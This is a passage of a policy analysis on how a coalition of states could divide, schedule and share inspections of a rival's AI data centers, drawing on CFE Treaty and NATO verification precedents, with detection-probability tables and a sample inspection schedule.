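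The limit also gives State A a reason to want partners, since it could not use all 40 inspections alone even if it had the staff.

A rival would probably object to the rule, though, because it has no allies. If it could inspect 20 percent of the coalition's sites, it would be entitled to 80 inspections, 56 of them in State A. But each coalition member could refuse to accept more than half of its quota from one state, which would cut the 80 to 40. The rival would then be checking 10 percent of the coalition's sites while the coalition checked 20 percent of the rival's. The rule worked in the CFE Treaty because there were several states on each side.

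State A could use the same numbers to argue that it deserves a large share, since it would receive 70 percent of the rival's visits. The others could answer that they depend on the results just as much. In 1992 the United States bargained its share up from a low starting figure, whereas here the smaller members would be bargaining the largest member's share down. That may be easier if a 50 percent rule in the agreement already makes most of the reduction.

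### What counts as one site

All these numbers depend on how the agreement counts sites. Data centers vary far more in size than the brigades and air wings that the CFE Treaty counted. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. They range from under 50 megawatts to 1,246 megawatts at Colossus 2 in Memphis, and the five largest have about 28 percent of that capacity.

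A state that hosts one giant site would therefore owe the same number of inspections as a state that hosts one small one. Quotas based on computing power would avoid this, but the number of inspections would then depend on a chip count supplied by the host. Power capacity may be a safer basis, because outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group does this by counting the fans and cooling units outside a building in satellite images. Where Epoch could compare its cooling model with another estimate, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

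The boundary of a site matters too. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, according to one report cited in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If each of those 50 buildings counted as a site, a 20 percent rule would produce ten inspections a year there. A campus counted as one site might go years without a visit, but inspectors who did come could enter every building. Russia's use of separate boundaries in 1992 to keep inspectors out of shared areas suggests that negotiators should decide together what adds to the quota and which areas a team may enter once inside.

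Many data centers also run work for someone other than their owner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a system's location does not necessarily show who uses it, and Epoch says arrangements between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret. The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* addressed a comparable problem by letting inspectors enter premises used by another member state only when a representative of that state was on the escort team. An AI agreement could give foreign tenants the same right to be present, but that right would need a time limit, or a tenant could block an inspection by failing to send anyone.

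### A schedule for one year

The matrix below uses the second division with the 50 percent limit applied. The rival has 80 sites in its north, 60 in the east, 40 in the south and 20 in the west, and each region receives inspections in proportion to its number of sites. Each letter represents one inspection led by the state with that letter.

| Region | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
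|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A, A, B, C | A, A, G, H | A, A, D, E | A, A, B, I |
| East | A, D, E | A, A, I | A, F, G | A, A, H |
| South | A, F | A, J | A, C | A, D |
| West | A | B | A | C |

Unlike NATO, the coalition could divide the list of sites as well as the dates. If there were 200 sites and 40 visits a year, a small joint staff could give each visiting team its own list of five sites, so that no two teams could visit the same site that year. Each team's lead nation would then choose one site from the list without telling its partners which.

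The lists would have to stay secret. In this scheme each site appears on one list, for one quarter, so a rival that obtained the lists would know the nine months when each site was safe from inspection. Drawing new lists at random just before each quarter would remove most of this weakness, though a site would occasionally be listed again. A member with good reason to suspect a site outside its list would need another way to inspect it, such as an inspection held in reserve.

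With only 40 inspections a year, scheduling conflicts between teams would be rare if visits were short. If the rival could refuse to admit more than two teams at a time and each stayed two weeks, there would be time for 52 visits a year. If checking a site's work took three weeks, there would be time for only 34, and the coalition could not use its whole quota. The limit on simultaneous teams hardly mattered for NATO's total in 1992, when a visit lasted two days, but it might matter a great deal for data center inspections.

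### How much coordination adds

Suppose 2 of the 200 sites are in violation, and inspectors recognize a violation when they visit the site. If they visit 40 different sites chosen at random, the chance of missing the first violating site is 160/200, and the chance of then missing the second is 159/199. The chance of missing both is the product, about 64 percent, so the coalition has about a 36 percent chance of finding at least one. With 40 independent random picks, which can repeat a site, the formula that Koulik and Kokoski used gives about 33 percent.

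| Visits | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|
| State J alone, one visit | 1% |
| State A alone, 20 different sites | 19% |
| Ten states, 40 independent random picks | 33% |
| Ten states, 40 different sites | 36% |
| Ten states, each picking four at random from the same 20 sites | 17% |
| Ten states, all visiting the same four sites | 4% |

Avoiding repeats therefore gains only three percentage points if members choose sites at random, but much more if they all prefer the same sites. They might, since the allies mostly wanted to go to Russia in 1992, and members of an AI coalition would probably want to see the biggest and best-known data centers.

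They might be right to. The last two rows of the table assume that a violation is equally likely anywhere, but a forbidden training run that needs tens of thousands of chips can only happen at a large site, unless the operator spreads it over several. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends limiting any inspections to the largest clusters. The coalition could compromise by visiting the ten largest sites once each and spreading the other 30 visits over the remaining 190. If both violations were among the smaller sites, its chance of finding at least one would fall from 36 to 29 percent, but inspectors would have visited every large site that year.

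A second visit to a data center may also be more useful than a second visit to a tank depot. An operator can switch chips from permitted to forbidden work without moving them, so a clean inspection in February is weak evidence of compliance in June. By this reasoning, a coalition should plan some repeat visits if it restricts what the chips do, but avoid them if it only limits the number of chips.

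### Mixed teams of commercial rivals

A guest inspector in a data center might see how the operator arranges, cools and connects its machines, which could help the operator's competitors in the guest's home country. A guest inspector at a Hungarian air base in 1993 saw nothing of commercial value to companies at home. Fear of losing trade secrets has hurt inspection plans before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason.

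But the rival would probably worry more about State A than about its guests. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If State A is the United States, its inspectors come from the country with the most companies able to use what the inspectors learn. A guest from a state without a large AI industry adds little to the risk that a company will benefit from an inspection. The rival might even prefer such guests, since they would have less reason to exaggerate what they found.

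Members also compete with one another. State B might suspect State A of using its 20 visits to study the rival's industry, and a guest seat on State A's teams would let State B watch for that. NATO hardly needed guest seats for this purpose.

Two tools from the CFE Treaty would also work for data center inspections. First, each state gave the others a list of at most 400 inspectors, and the host could object to individuals. An AI agreement could also bar from the lists anyone who had recently worked for an AI or chip company, although that would exclude many of the people who understand the equipment. Second, the host could declare equipment or a place a "sensitive point" and delay, limit or refuse access to it. Koulik and Kokoski warned that a host that always took the toughest option would arouse suspicion and hamper inspections.

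*The Closing Window* (2026) raises a more basic obstacle, which is that major powers may find intrusive verification unacceptable at sensitive sites, though it cites the START nuclear treaties as a partial precedent. Mixed teams would not overcome such a refusal. If a rival does admit inspectors, mixed teams look workable for counting chips, because the count reveals little that is secret. When inspectors check models, data and code, each added nationality is another possible source of leaks, so guest inspectors should join those checks only once the methods for hiding that material from inspectors work.

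### A shared record of findings

If State J can read every report, it has the coalition's 36 percent chance of finding a violation instead of its own 1 percent chance. Small allies got the same benefit from NATO's VERITY database. On these numbers, sharing reports is the most valuable method for every state except State A.

A full copy of the findings would be dangerous to hold, however. It would show where the rival keeps its chips, how many it has and how it connects them, which would help anyone planning sabotage, a cyberattack or a competing business. The risk of theft would grow with each member that held a copy. If, for illustration, each of the ten had a 2 percent chance a year of losing its copy, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 18 percent. Knowing this, the rival might refuse to let its partner in the agreement pass on any of the findings.

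A smaller record would keep most of the benefit. All ten states could see which site a team visited, when, what it checked and whether the result matched the declaration. The lead nation and the host would keep the details and produce them in a dispute. But State J would be trusting another government's verdict without seeing the evidence, and the United States did not rely on reports alone even with its NATO allies. Combining this record with guest seats would therefore work better than using either alone.

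The record should include chip serial numbers if the members can protect them. A host could move the same chips from one site to another ahead of two different teams, and neither team would notice unless somebody compared the numbers. Koulik and Kokoski discussed a similar idea for the CFE Treaty, which was to put physical tags on permitted weapons. Inspectors would then not have to count everything, because a single untagged tank would be a violation. They thought negotiators may have left out a full tagging system because there were so many weapons and because the treaty did not monitor factories, the natural place to attach tags. There are more chips than tanks, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Tagging at the factory could therefore cover most of them, though not those that China makes itself.

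Cameras would reduce the need for repeat visits. Scher suggested that international inspectors install their own cameras inside data centers, pointed at the chips, and that the parties jointly monitor the gates through which equipment enters and leaves. He rated the gate monitoring as feasible within two years. Ten governments can share one camera feed without using up any inspections, so the coalition would only have to divide the work of watching the footage.

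### After a refusal

If a rival refused an inspection, a data center coalition could keep allocating inspections, as the VCC did in December 2007. How well that worked would depend on which members the rival refused.

If the rival turned away only State A, the other nine could take over State A's 20 inspections. The total would stay at 40, the chance of detection would not change, and the rival would see that it gained nothing by singling out one member. But the nine would have to lead twice as many visits as planned, which they could do only if they had kept enough trained people. This is an argument against letting State A do nearly everything, even if it does the work better and at its own expense.

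If the rival refused everyone, a provisional allocation would keep a plan ready and take little work, but it would go out of date faster than NATO's did. The VCC could use Russia's data from the previous year because the number of objects changed slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. Chinese sites may grow more slowly. Epoch estimates that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Even at that rate, a year-old list of sites would be a poor guide to where most of the computing was.

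NATO members kept making requests for almost four years before they stopped meeting their own obligations to Russia. In that time, a rival developing AI could train several generations of models. This suggests that the coalition should agree in advance how long to keep asking, perhaps six months, and what each member will do when that time runs out. It could also agree on how to treat a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation practice, inspectors can presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide, and that an AI agreement could define refusal itself as a violation.

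### Consensus and urgent inspections

In the VCC, the allies needed consensus only to divide and schedule inspections. Under the CFE Treaty, a single state could demand a challenge inspection without giving a reason or asking an international body. Koulik and Kokoski thought this suited inspections that touched directly on a state's security. A similar rule for data centers would let one coalition member respond to a suspected training run without waiting for consensus.

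*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. This draft agreement proposes a coalition that would include both rivals, with an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. The council would approve challenge inspections and act only by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also supports separate verification by each of the two governments, so they would not depend on the council alone, though other members might.

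The ten states could hold back six of their 40 inspections, or 15 percent, the share that the CFE Treaty allowed for challenge inspections in its baseline period. Any member could use one without approval, after telling the joint staff the region and date so that two teams did not arrive together. With 34 scheduled visits to different sites instead of 40, the chance of finding at least one of two violations falls from 36 to 31 percent, and a single good lead would easily make up for that loss. Each member would need a limit so that State A, for example, could not use all six by March.

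Such leads are likely to matter. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. A government with smuggled chips might leave some of them out of its declaration, so the agreement would have to allow reserve inspections at undeclared sites, as the CFE Treaty did.

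Slow decisions are less of a drawback for punishment. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. Members can also keep dividing inspections each year by consensus, with a default that applies when one of them objects. The obvious default is to repeat the previous year's division, although the Open Skies Treaty had such a rule on paper and still lost a year of flights in 2018.

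### Whether an international agency would make pooling unnecessary

An agency with its own inspectors would make all 40 visits and give every member the same report. Members would have no quotas to divide or guest seats to trade, and the rival would not have to admit State A's officials. If such an agency existed and worked, most of the arrangements described here would be unnecessary.

An international agency for AI would take time to build. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to reach its model agreement on inspections, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The paper supports an agency for AI but leaves trial inspections of data centers to a late phase. Any training, site lists and report forms that a coalition developed in the meantime would be useful to the agency later.

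An agency would still depend on its members for leads, above all about states with secret data centers, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists first among possible violators. Governments with good intelligence would therefore influence where the agency sent inspectors, while small members would see only where the inspectors went.

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a central technical body but still gives "special consideration" to independent American and Chinese verification, which is some reason to think national inspections would survive alongside a central body. Inspectors under the draft would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. If each of the 200 sites in the invented case needed four resident inspectors, the coalition would need 800 people, twice the staff of Germany's verification center in 1992. Someone would have to decide which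 countries supplied the inspectors, which paid for them and which got the posts at the largest sites. These decisions differ from dividing 40 visits, but most of the same arguments would come up.

The objection is strongest if the rival would accept a neutral inspector but refuse a bloc. NATO did not face that problem because the Warsaw Pact states had signed a treaty built around two groups. A single state facing a coalition of ten has less reason to agree to such a treaty. If it insisted on a neutral agency, the coalition could have a well-made inspection schedule but no access, as the allies did in Russia after 2007.
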